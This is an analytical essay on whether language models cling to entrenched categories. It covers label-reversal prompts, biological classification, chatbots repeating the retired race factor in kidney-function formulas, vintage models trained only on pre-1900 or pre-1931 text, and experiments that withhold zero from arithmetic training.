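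The human standard in these comparisons also includes mistakes from everyday classification. Shani and colleagues' list of birds includes the bat, though as a very poor example of one, and their list of fruit includes squash, which botanists count as a fruit but cooks do not. An overall score does not show whether a model put the bat with the birds, or whether doing so would be correct.

### When the prompt contradicts a label

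If models depend on learned categories, we can test how readily they give them up when told to. A common test reverses the labels in a few worked examples. The prompt contains favourable film reviews marked "negative" and hostile ones marked "positive", followed by a new review for the model to label. A model that follows the examples should reverse its usual answer.

Small models were bad at learning reversed labels in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025). On two collections of reviews, 51.6 and 52.6 percent of their answers agreed with the reversed labels. That is about chance with two possible labels, so the examples disturbed the usual meaning of the words without establishing the new one. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) used different tasks, which required models to understand a given context, and all of its models learned the reversed labels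 from the prompt. Those built on self-attention, the mechanism by which most language models relate each word to earlier ones, improved most as the number of examples grew.

Models can also regroup things within a prompt. Sobotka and colleagues trained two models with a billion parameters each to project a property from one invented thing to its partner. They then gave the models a prompt in which the first thing shared its properties with a different one. As the examples accumulated, the models began to project more to the new partner than to the old one. A modest number of sentences in a prompt achieved this regrouping, which further training had achieved only imperfectly.

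The studies used different models and different tasks, so comparing them can't show that entrenchment explains the difference, even though "positive" has been used far more than the invented taxonomy. A better experiment would give several made-up labels different amounts of use in training, reverse each of them in a prompt, and count how many examples it takes for the model to switch.

### Knowing a classification and using it

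Language models can recite scientific classifications very well. In *BioSpark* (2023), which describes a system that looks for engineering ideas in biology, GPT-4 classified 90 organisms from their names alone. It got every domain, kingdom, phylum and class right, along with 87 of the orders, 85 of the families and 89 of the genera. This doesn't show which grouping GPT-4 would use to generalize a property when a question doesn't mention classification.

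People do something similar. In 1994, Barbara Malt asked adults how much H₂O various liquids contain and whether each one is water. According to Khalidi's later survey of research on natural kinds, people thought tea was almost entirely H₂O but did not call it water. They did use the word for the liquid in a sewer, which they thought contained much less H₂O. They knew the chemist's category but sorted the liquids by another, which took account of where a liquid comes from and what it is for.

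None of the experiments above can detect this in a model, because their everyday and scientific categories nearly always agree. For example, cooks and zoologists both call a robin a bird. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the right grouping also depends on the property. Bears and whales are likely to share a biological property, such as having a certain artery, because both are mammals, while tigers and eagles might share a way of studying their prey. "Daxable" could be either sort of property, so their items don't test whether models take this difference into account. I found no published experiment that sets everyday groupings against scientific ones and asks models to generalize.

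Such an experiment would be cheap to run. It needs sets of three organisms in which the familiar relative and the closest relative differ, like the salmon and the cow in the case of the lungfish. There are plenty of others:

| Organism with the new property | Everyday companion | Closer relative by descent |
|---|---|---|
| Crocodile | Lizard | Pigeon |
| Falcon | Hawk | Parrot |
| Horseshoe crab | Lobster | Spider |
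| Termite | Ant | Cockroach |
| Mushroom | Moss | Beetle |

In one conversation, the experimenter asks whether hawks or parrots are more closely related to falcons, and keeps only the sets that the model gets right. In a separate conversation, without mentioning ancestry, the experimenter says that falcons have a rare change in a gene with no known function and asks whether hawks or parrots are more likely to have it. In a third, the experimenter asks about a property tied to hunting, such as a parasite caught from prey.

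A model that applies the zoology it has learned should choose the parrot for the gene and the hawk for the parasite. Choosing the hawk both times would mean that it has learned the scientific classification but projects along the everyday one. Choosing the parrot both times would also be a mistake, because the scientific classification doesn't help with the parasite. Zoologists and laypeople should answer the same questions, since the model might resemble either group. The experimenter should also repeat the gene question after a sentence saying that falcons are closer to parrots. If that sentence changes the answer, the model had the right category available but used it only when prompted. This is a smaller problem for a zoologist who knows what to ask than for a patient whose doctor's software still relies on an abandoned category, such as race in kidney formulas.

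Agreement with zoologists would not prove that the model predicts well. To test that, the experimenter would replace the invented gene with real ones from genomes published after the model's training ended, and count how often the model names the species that carries the change.

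## Race in kidney-function formulas: a retired category that models repeat

In September 2021 a US medical task force recommended that laboratories stop using race to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work. Doctors and researchers had used it for more than twenty years, and language models still learn from their papers, textbooks and online calculators. We can therefore use the case to test whether models keep projecting with a category after experts have retired it.

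### How race entered the formulas

The glomerular filtration rate is how fast the kidneys clear waste from the blood. A doctor can measure it by infusing a chemical such as iothalamate and tracking how quickly the chemical passes into the urine. *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI* calls this the gold standard, but an estimate is more practical. Laboratories usually calculate the estimate, or eGFR, from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up when the kidneys filter poorly. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for US transplant waiting lists, defines a normal value for adults under 60 as above 90 millilitres per minute (OPTN, 2022). Patients below 15 eventually need dialysis or a transplant.

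A muscular person can have more creatinine than a slight person whose kidneys work equally well, so the formulas also include age and sex. In 1999 the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) study, with 197 Black and 1,304 white participants, found higher creatinine in the Black participants at the same measured filtration rate. The researchers added race to their formula, and the version that came into general use multiplied a Black patient's estimate by 1.212. In 2009 the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published a more accurate formula with a multiplier of 1.159.

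*Promoting Anti-Racism in Clinical Practice* recounts that researchers attributed the difference to muscle mass, which they presumed differs by race. They had not shown that it does. OPTN points out that the studies lacked data on participants' diet, medicines and social circumstances, all of which can affect creatinine, and that the Black participants did not represent the Black population as a whole. The jade collector made a similar mistake when he generalized from fifty Burmese stones.

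### One patient, three estimates

Suppose a 59-year-old man has 3.5 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9, the 2009 formula divides 141 by (creatinine ÷ 0.9) raised to the power 1.209, which here is 5.17. It then multiplies by 0.993 for each year of age, or 0.661 for 59 years, and gives 18.0. If his record lists him as Black, the formula multiplies this by 1.159 and gives 20.9.

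| Formula | Estimate | 20 or less? |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, patient not recorded as Black | 18.0 | yes |
| 2009, patient recorded as Black | 20.9 | no |
| 2021, any patient | 19.3 | yes |

The last column matters because an adult on the US kidney list starts to build up waiting time only when his filtration rate is 20 or less or he begins dialysis, even if a hospital registers him earlier. People who have waited longer generally get a kidney sooner. If this man's record did not list him as Black, his waiting time would have begun at once with the same blood test.

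For the 2021 formula, researchers fitted new coefficients to data without a race variable. This man's result falls between the two old estimates. Deleting the race factor from the 2009 formula would instead have given him 18.0, whatever his race.

### Why the task force dropped race

The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up the task force in July 2020. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* lists the six criteria the task force used to compare the alternatives, including agreement with measured filtration rates and consequences for patients. The task force chose the 2021 formula because it leaves out race, its developers used data from a diverse population, its possible harms do not fall mainly on one group, and every laboratory could adopt it immediately.

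Williams (2023) disagrees in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, arguing that the old formulas led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and other patients as direct measurement would have. He also cites a projection that the new formula will remove the diagnosis of chronic kidney disease from 5.51 million white and other non-Black adults. In the worked example, the estimate for a man not recorded as Black also moves in this direction, rising from 18.0 to 19.3.

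Accuracy alone could hardly settle the dispute. One common measure is the share of estimates that fall within 30 percent of the measured rate. If this man's measured rate were 18, any estimate from 12.6 to 23.4 would count as accurate, including all three of his. A single measurement could not refute either formula the way one nephrite bowl refuted the claim about the density of jade. The task force had to weigh how the errors affected patients, which Goodman's rule does not consider.

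OPTN's board barred race-based formulas in June 2022, and *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* gives 27 July as the date the ban took effect. In December the board also voted to correct the waiting times of people already on the list. According to OPTN's *FAQs about eGFR waiting time modifications*, a candidate must be registered as Black or African American to qualify, and must have had an estimate above 20 with the race factor that would have been 20 or less without it. The American Kidney Fund reports that the correction shortened the wait for more than 21,000 people, by just over a year and a half on average. So although the task force retired the category "Black" for predicting filtration, the category stayed in the records, where hospitals needed it to find the people the old formula had held back.

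### What chatbots answered in 2023

Two years after the recommendation, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, tested four commercial chatbots: OpenAI's ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. They wrote nine questions about discredited formulas and common misconceptions and asked each model every question five times, clearing the conversation in between, for a total of 45 answers per model. Two physicians checked every answer for debunked claims about race, and a third settled disagreements.

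All four models failed at least some of the time on kidney function and lung capacity. When asked how to calculate eGFR, with no mention of race, both OpenAI models sometimes recommended using race, and some of their answers cited the claim about muscle mass as the reason. The models gave race-based answers to the lung question only when it mentioned a Black patient. In one such answer, GPT-4 gave normal values 10 to 15 percent lower for Black people than for white people. All four models also described racial differences in skin thickness that do not exist.

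Yet none of the models' answers claimed that white people have larger brains, and nearly all their answers about the genetic basis of race called it a social construct. Models that rejected the supposed biological basis of a race-based formula in one conversation still projected with race in another by recommending the formula.

Five runs are enough to show that a model sometimes gives a bad answer, but they give only a rough idea of how often. The physicians also didn't ask a group of doctors the same questions, so their results don't show whether a patient would have been better off asking a doctor.

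### Later tests

*A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* tested Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical models, on the same nine questions. Med-PaLM 2 gave sound answers about genetics, lung capacity and brain size, but the researchers still found some of the behaviours that Omiye and colleagues had reported.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a more precise test in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*. They invented 20,000 patients who differed in age, sex, creatinine and race, and asked three models to estimate each patient's filtration rate. They then fitted an equation of the same form as the 2009 formula to each model's answers. The fitted multiplier for Black patients shows how much the model raised its estimates because of race, whether or not it mentioned a formula.

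| Source of the multiplier | Multiplier | An estimate of 18 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| MDRD formula | 1.212 | 21.8 |
| 2009 CKD-EPI formula | 1.159 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 20.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 22.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 18.1 |

GPT-4's multiplier is almost the same as the 2009 formula's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's is larger than either retired factor, so it was probably not just reproducing one of the two formulas. Gemini 1.5 Pro made almost no adjustment. GPT-4's and Claude's estimates were also too high in general, averaging 112 and 109 for patients who averaged 93 under the 2021 formula, so removing the race factor alone would not have made them safe to use.

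The paper is from 2026, but it tested model versions from 2023 and 2024. At least two models released well after the recommendation still applied the adjustment. The results don't show whether 2026 systems also apply it, and Gemini's near-zero factor is a reason not to assume they do.

The retired factor still appears in a current test of medical calculation. Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, audited the 55 calculators in the benchmark MedCalc-Bench Verified. They judged that guidelines had replaced four of them, including the MDRD formula with its factor of 1.212, but the benchmark still marks the old results as correct. The audit is preliminary and relied on one annotator. A model that computes the MDRD formula correctly on request also does not necessarily choose it for a patient. But a developer who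 rewarded a model in training for matching such an answer key would be teaching it the retired factor again.

### Why the old adjustment persists

Omiye and colleagues suggest that the models absorbed older and inaccurate material because training does not assess the quality of research. This is a plausible inference rather than a finding, since the companies had not disclosed their training data. The dates are consistent with it, because a model from 2023 could have learned from 22 years of text that treated the race factor as standard and at most two years of text written after the recommendation.

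Evidence from other parts of medicine gives the idea some support. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected 512 medical questions whose answers had changed between successive editions of systematic reviews, which pool the results of many studies. Eight models had to answer each question with "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and they gave the outdated answer 32 to 41 percent of the time.

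A model choosing at random among three options would give the outdated answer a third of the time, so this result is less bad than it sounds. It is more informative to compare each model's score against the old answers with its score against the new ones. Six of the eight models matched the old answers only slightly better, by less than five points each, and Llama 3.3 matched the new ones better by more than seven points.

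Vladika and colleagues also searched the training text of OLMo 2, one of the few models whose developers publish that text. The titles of older reviews appeared more often than those of recent ones, probably because the older titles have had more time to spread across the web. The researchers think this repetition fixes old conclusions more firmly in a model, but they did not test this by varying the training text.

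Goodman's measure of entrenchment similarly counts past projections of a hypothesis that has since been rejected. Each time a laboratory multiplied a Black patient's estimate by 1.159, it projected from the people in the original studies to someone new. Those projections still count after the formula's rejection in 2021, and the new formula started with none. Physicians gave up more than a single hypothesis when they stopped using race to estimate kidney function, as mineralogists did when they stopped using "jade" to predict density.

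The amount of text about a category may still not reflect how often people have projected it. Most laboratory reports never reach the web, so millions of projections are missing from training corpora. An article arguing that laboratories should drop the race factor adds text about it without projecting it, as a history of astrology does with "born under Saturn".

### Corrections and clinicians

Models do learn from such arguments. Even in 2023, they gave the modern view when asked about brain size and the genetics of race. Omiye and colleagues suggest that later training, in which people grade a model's answers, may have corrected the best-known falsehoods but missed the formulas. If they are right, a developer could correct a model's answers about the formulas in the same way.

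Supplying the right source when someone asks a question is quicker. Vladika and colleagues gave five of their models the abstract of the first paper returned by a search of the medical literature. The models' scores against the latest answers rose by 3 to 16 points, although many answers were still wrong. Formulas seem easier to supply than conclusions. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues gave an open model with 32 billion parameters the text of the MDRD formula and the patient's values, and let it write a short program to do the calculation. It was right in all 100 runs. When it had to recall the formula and find the values in the patient's notes itself, it failed in 90 of 100 runs. A model that depends this much on the text it is given should be easy to move to the 2021 formula, but it will follow an outdated guideline just as readily. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues therefore recommend that any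 medical calculator, human or automated, state which version of a formula it uses.

People also hold on to discredited ideas about race. *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* (Deb and Rodman, 2024) compares the answers of 222 medical students and residents in an earlier experiment with two models' answers to the same questions. The questions included 11 false statements about biological differences between Black and white people. The trainees rated 12 percent of these as at least possibly true, compared with 9 percent for GPT-4 and 24 percent for Gemini Pro. The difference between GPT-4 and the trainees was not statistically significant. Among both people and models, raters who accepted more false statements were less likely to give Black patients a high pain rating.

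This is weaker evidence about the models than it seems. Each prompt described a particular trainee's age, sex and year of study, so a model may have been imitating what such a person would say. The trainees' answers were also at least eight years old by then, and none of the questions was about estimating kidney function. The study does give reason to doubt that a doctor reviewing a model's answer will catch this kind of error, since the doctor may have learned it too.

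A doctor's habits matter less for kidney function, though, because the laboratory usually does the calculation. Once the laboratory changes its software, every doctor it serves receives the new estimate, including those who have never heard of the task force. Some transplant programmes told OPTN that the switch had not been difficult, though they first had to arrange it with their laboratories. A chatbot that calculates from memory bypasses this safeguard. It could call the laboratory's calculator instead, and a developer can make that change for all users at once, whereas hospitals have to switch one by one.

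None of these studies isolates the effect of old text, because the models they compare also differ in size, design and later training. A cleaner test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one only on text from before September 2021 and the other on later text as well, and compare the multipliers they use for Black patients.

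## Models trained only on old text

Any medical model trained before September 2021 would have learned the race factor as standard practice, because it was standard then. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) extend this worry to whole systems of thought. They suggest that an AI agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, one from 1,000 years ago in terms of God, and one from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these by running experiments and changing their principles to fit the results. An agent that can't test its ideas against the world, they argue, will become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

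David Silver and Richard Sutton propose a remedy from their own field, reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial, error and reward. They want agents to act in the world and learn from measured results. If human experts grade an agent's ideas without trying them out, the agent cannot discover a strategy that the experts underrate. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more by working with formal proof software. According to rustj's *The Shape of the Ask*, Silver repeated the argument in a WIRED interview in April 2026.

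History supports them on the need for experiments, but a person can change a theory without having run the experiments. Einstein developed general relativity, his theory of gravity, largely from measurements that other people had published, such as those of Mercury's orbit. A corpus of old text contains such measurements as well as the theories of its time. To test whether a language model can use the measurements to challenge the theories, researchers can train a vintage model, which learns only from text written before a chosen date.

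Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known test of this kind, which he described at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (The Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*). A developer would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it arrived at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis said that today's systems "clearly would not be capable" of it (Business Chief, *DeepMind CEO*). Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1911 is no substitute, because such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge bears on a question only indirectly (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026).

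### What the model would have to give up

A 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. By then Einstein had published special relativity (1905) and the idea that gravity is locally indistinguishable from acceleration (1907), so the model's training text could include both. The model would still have to work out that gravity is a curvature of space and time, and find the equations. A model whose text stops at 1900 would also have to abandon the assumption of a single universal time.

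*The Coherence Principle* (2026) shows more exactly how the date matters. It assigns a theory a starting probability that depends on how well the theory agrees with the principles of accepted physics. General relativity starts far behind Newton's theory under the principles of 1900 but ahead of it under those of 1915, before anyone considers the decisive measurements. The order changes because special relativity had ruled out influences that travel faster than light, and Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance.

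Goodman's count of projections would not have come to favor Einstein's relative time so quickly. In 1911 physicists had been predicting with universal time for more than two centuries and with relative time for six years. The training text of a language model with a 1911 cutoff would also contain far more Newtonian physics than relativity. If the model followed the bulk of that text, the newer physics included by a later cutoff might help it less than it helped Einstein.

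Some researchers doubt that a later cutoff or a larger model would be enough. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) states the objection that language models recombine what they have read, whereas special relativity required abandoning the concepts of 1905. This contrast is too sharp, because Einstein kept two familiar ideas, that the laws of physics are the same for everyone in steady motion and that the speed of light does not depend on the motion of its source. He found that both could be true only if people in relative motion disagree about which events are simultaneous. Combining old ideas in a new way can therefore require abandoning another old idea, just as Curie used old predicates to establish a new one.

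Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that the difficulty lies in coming up with the new theory. He distinguishes abduction, which proposes an explanation that nobody has stated, from induction, which generalizes from many cases, and deduction, which derives consequences. Einstein had too few measurements for induction, and one cannot deduce a theory's axioms. Zahavy grants that a language model could plausibly do the deductions if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions, but he thinks it has no mechanism for producing those assumptions.

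If he is right, a model could fail Hassabis's test without being conservative in the sense of the charge against Goodman. Goodman's rule is for choosing between hypotheses that somebody has already stated. A model that never produces the hypothesis of curved space-time has not rejected it in favour of a better entrenched one. A developer could distinguish failing to produce a theory from rejecting it by giving the model both theories and the evidence, then measuring which theory it assigns the higher probability.

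A related paper, *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026), is about when a theory should be replaced. Classical physics implied that a hot body gives off unlimited energy at high frequencies. In 1900 Max Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy only in lumps of size *hν*, a fixed constant times the frequency. The paper concludes that corrections can absorb a small discrepancy but that an infinite one requires new axioms. This fits the history badly, because Planck was responding mainly to new measurements at low frequencies, which departed modestly from an existing formula. The infinity became a famous problem only later. Since a small discrepancy can be the one that matters, it is harder to say when a model should stop correcting a theory and replace its axioms.

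### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, made an early attempt at such a test in 2026. His model, Machina Mirabilis, has 3.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It was trained on about 22 billion tokens, or word fragments, of pre-1900 text. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) lists a released version, under the name GPT-1900, that was further trained to follow instructions.

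Hla gave the model four physics problems to see whether it would reach the ideas behind quantum mechanics and relativity. One concerned the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. For the problem on gravity, he gave the model Einstein's elevator thought experiment, in which a passenger in a closed elevator cannot tell whether the elevator is at rest on Earth or accelerating through empty space.

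Most of the model's answers were failures. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report based on an article in *Nature*, the model mostly imitated the phrasing of old texts. Once, when asked about the photoelectric effect, it suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to Einstein's 1905 proposal that light consists of separate quanta, but the model did not develop the idea. Hla judged the model too small for meaningful reasoning.

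The answer about pulses may also be less original than it looks. In 1897 the physicist George Stokes explained X-rays as a succession of independent pulses in the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. The model could have learned this idea from its training text and extended it from X-rays to light. That would still be interesting, and scientists often get new hypotheses this way. But Einstein's quanta differ from pulses in the ether. Each quantum carries an energy fixed by the light's frequency, which made his proposal useful because it yields a prediction about the electrons.

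Hla's prompts also helped the model by pointing it to the results that mattered. Physicists in 1900 had many unexplained results to choose from, including the heat capacities of gases, the spectra of the elements and Mercury's orbit, and nobody could tell them which ones would overturn classical physics. The elevator story helps even more, because it already contains the equivalence of gravity and acceleration. A model that states this equivalence after reading the story has only drawn the conclusion the story implies.

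### Talkie

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger vintage model in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, drawn from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. To test how well the model predicts later events, they took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature and measured how improbable each description was under the model.

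Surprise is measured in bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one letter. One bit per byte means the model gave each correct letter a probability of about a half. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The rise suggests that most later text had been kept out of the training data, but it reveals little about categories. In a sentence about the 1960s, the name of a new politician or country can raise surprise as easily as a new kind of thing can.

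The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports Talkie's forecast for 2026, which has railways all over Europe and steamships that take ten days between London and New York. The forecast looks like the echo that Silver and Sutton predict, but it is odd even for 1930. Ten days was a good time in the 1850s, but by 1930 the fastest liners crossed the Atlantic in under five days, and Charles Lindbergh had flown it in 1927.

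Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports that Talkie also predicted, in an exchange with its developers, that talking pictures "will never replace silent films", although Hollywood had largely stopped making silent films by 1930. A few conversations prove little, and Talkie's answers vary. It predicted for one questioner that a second world war was unlikely and for another that it would begin in 1936. But a forecast of ten-day crossings is what one would expect from a model that weights decades of older text as heavily as the latest news. According to David Duvenaud, one of its developers, Talkie does not seem able to work out its own cutoff date. Unlike a physicist in 1911, a vintage model may be unable to identify the newer of two conflicting papers.

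The developers also trained a "modern twin" on text from the web. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* describes the twin as identical in architecture and training compute, so the pair comes close to providing the controlled comparison that the kidney studies lacked. Talkie did about as well as the twin on basic language understanding and arithmetic but worse on knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved that gap. The rest may come from the subjects that old books cover or from errors in scanning them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the categories' age.

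Programming is a harder test, since nobody had written a computer program in a modern language by 1930. Levine and colleagues showed their vintage models a few examples in Python and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved only problems that needed a single line or a small change to an example. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet. Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. The old books it was trained on presumably covered ciphers and subtraction, so this is a small example of old knowledge applied to a new kind of object. Results improved slowly with model size, but the twins did far better.

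Levine and colleagues also propose testing whether vintage models can arrive at later inventions and discoveries. Their examples include Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind photocopiers. Helicopters were already a familiar category, since inventors had been building experimental ones since 1907. Reinventing the photocopier would show skill in combining familiar categories, because Carlson combined two known effects, that some materials conduct electricity only in light and that charged surfaces attract powder. Only something like Turing's paper would test whether a model can add a category, because Turing had to define a new class, the numbers that a machine can calculate by following fixed rules.

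In April 2026 the developers planned to release a model that summer at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. They estimated that a trillion tokens of old text would eventually be enough to train one comparable to the original ChatGPT. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still listed the 13-billion-parameter Talkie among the largest historical models.

### Later vintage models

Smaller projects have multiplied because they are cheap. Constantin trained a model with 340 million parameters and a cutoff of 1900 for about 80 dollars. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TimeCapsule*, trained one with 1.2 billion parameters on texts from 1800 to 1875. When asked to explain a computer, the model called it a "hypertrophied lung", meaning an abnormally enlarged one. *TimeCapsule* treats such answers as clues to how Victorians sorted the world. This clue is doubtful, because "computer" was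 already an English word for a person who does calculations, so a Victorian would more likely have thought of a clerk. A small model trained on many medical books may just have produced a common medical phrase.

The more recent *Chronologic* (2026) compares Talkie with modern models at representing the past. When the test measured which of several answers a model found most probable, Talkie's base version did best in every category. Some modern models did worse than chance on certain questions, because a wrong answer in modern prose seemed likelier to them than the authentic one. When the models had to write their answers out, the order changed:

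| Model | Knowledge score | Dating error (years) | Human authenticity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, chat version | 22.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50.2 | 84.2 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98.2 | 14.9 | 27.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.4 | 6.6 | 24.0 |

The two strongest modern models contain far more knowledge about the past than Talkie does, and Kimi K3 also keeps closer to the right date. These models have learned new categories but can still use old ones on request. The problem with probabilities also affects the test suggested above for Einstein's theory and its rival. Both theories would have to be written in the prose of the period, or the model might give the new one a low probability because of its style.

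### Leaks and modern teachers

A vintage model can also succeed because the answer was in its training text. Talkie's text was supposed to end in 1930, but Levine and colleagues found that the model had learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Such facts get in through misdated documents and through introductions that later editors added to old books. One modern preface to a volume of Einstein's papers might spoil the result of Hassabis's test.

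Modern text-recognition systems read old pages more accurately than older software does, but they sometimes insert modern facts. To prevent such leaks, the Talkie team relied on the older software. In the team's experiments, a model trained on its raw output reached only 30 percent of the performance of a model trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple cleaning of the text raised this to 70 percent.

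*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks by asking about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the model's cutoff counts as evidence of leakage. A correct answer about an earlier event may also come from a modern account of it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a modern model, selected the events and scored the answers, so the test favours events that a modern model can recall and could miss a leak about an obscure physics result.

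Developers also use modern models to train vintage ones. To make Talkie follow instructions, its developers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers, and then trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, an earlier version of Talkie answered in bulleted lists. Silver and Sutton argue that a judge limits an agent to what the judge already understands. Here the judge has far more knowledge than the vintage model should have, and could pass some of it on. Each choice between two answers conveys at most one bit of information, but over thousands of physics answers that could add up to a good deal of twentieth-century physics. Levine and colleagues hope to use vintage models as judges instead.

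### How to read a failure or a success

Leaks of later text into the training data, modern judges and well-chosen prompts all make a vintage model look more inventive than it is. Small size and badly scanned text make it look less inventive, and they could explain the failures of Machina Mirabilis, which has 3.3 billion parameters, even if old categories played no part. Training a model of the same size on modern text would help check this. If that model was trained on accounts of relativity and still cannot apply it to a new problem, the vintage model had no real chance of deriving it.

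A much larger model might pass that check and still fail Hassabis's test, as nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have. In 1912 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a sensible theory of gravity that agreed with special relativity and left space-time flat. Observations of starlight bending near the sun in 1919 counted decisively against it. A vintage model that produced Nordström's theory would have replaced Newton's gravity with something better, but a grader looking for curved space-time would mark it wrong. Failure would be stronger evidence of entrenched categories if the model still preferred Newton's theory after reading Nordström's and Einstein's theories and the measurements that distinguish them.

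Success would refute the claim that a model trained on text can only recombine the concepts of its age. It would not refute Silver and Sutton, because the text or the prompt would have supplied results from other people's experiments. The number of answers the experimenters had to read would also matter. If a model produced curved space-time once in ten thousand attempts, among thousands of worse theories, the experimenters, not the model, would have chosen it, using their knowledge of which theory succeeded.

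*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) points out that an AI system might rediscover old theories and still find no comparable new ones, because the remaining theories are too complex or too hard to test. There is already some evidence that AI systems can produce new concepts in mathematics, where a proof can be checked without an experiment. 张 reports that in May 2026 an AI system refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance because the system introduced small new abstractions, though it also drew on ideas already in the literature.

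Mullainathan's own work gives a reason to think that human text isn't the only source of error. He and his colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model had learned no human theories, yet it arrived at a different, incorrect law for each system.

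## Experiments that withhold a concept or change a law

A vintage model lacks thousands of later ideas, so its failures are hard to trace to any one of them. Other researchers have made smaller changes by keeping a single concept out of the training data, erasing one from a trained model, or putting a model in a simulated world where a familiar law of physics is false.

### Arithmetic without zero

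In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained language models on single-digit arithmetic problems, such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13, but left out every problem that contained zero or had zero as its answer. They then tested the models on the missing problems, such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0.

The models did see the mark 0, because the training data included answers like 10 and 20. Their position was much like that of the Babylonians, who used a sign for an empty place but did not treat it as a number. The Babylonians wrote numbers in base 60, and the sign let them tell 3601 from 61. Brahmagupta defined zero as a number in India in 628.

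The main models had the same design and size as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. One had no prior training. Another had already learned English from web pages that the researchers had stripped of nearly all digits and mathematical symbols, and a third from web pages with the digits left in. They all mastered the ordinary problems, but their accuracy on problems involving zero never improved during training. Two open models with about a billion parameters also failed, after the researchers gave them new symbols for the digits so that they could not rely on arithmetic they had read.

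The researchers then mixed some zero problems into the 10,000 training problems. With 64 of them, the model that had learned English from the stripped text solved more than 60 percent of the zero problems in the test, and with 1,024 it solved more than 90 percent. On average, it needed 48.5 percent fewer zero problems than a model without English to do equally well.

This result gives evidence on both sides of the conservatism objection. The models had thousands of positive cases for the other numbers and none for zero, and they did not arrive at zero unaided, even though 3 − 3 has no answer without it. A critic of entrenchment would expect that. But the models learned zero once they had seen it used in 64 examples, only 0.64 percent of the training data, despite the vastly longer record of the other digits. Human-written text also made zero easier to learn, not harder. The objection concerns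 new concepts that somebody has already proposed, and on that point the experiment is evidence against it.

Two details make the failure harder to interpret. The researchers removed digits from the web pages by spelling numbers out, so the text still contained "nothing" and presumably "zero". The model trained on it may have lacked the numeral more than the idea, and Zeng and colleagues leave open whether it used such words. They also repeated the experiment with each of the other digits withheld in turn. Zero and nine were among the hardest to recover, and the middle digits were the easiest. In base 8 the hardest were zero and seven. Nine is no great conceptual advance on eight, so zero may be hard to recover partly because it is at the end of the range, where a model has fewer neighbouring digits to infer it from.

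### Forgotten algorithms

Withholding a concept from the start means training a new model, which is too expensive for large ones. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) instead used unlearning, further training meant to remove a chosen piece of knowledge. They chose 20 classic algorithms and tried to make three open models forget them one at a time. The training rewarded readable answers that revealed nothing about the algorithm.

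Each model then had to solve a programming problem with a time limit that suited the forgotten algorithm. It could run its code, and after a failed submission it received comments on what went wrong. Every success rate below comes from 128 attempts without hints.

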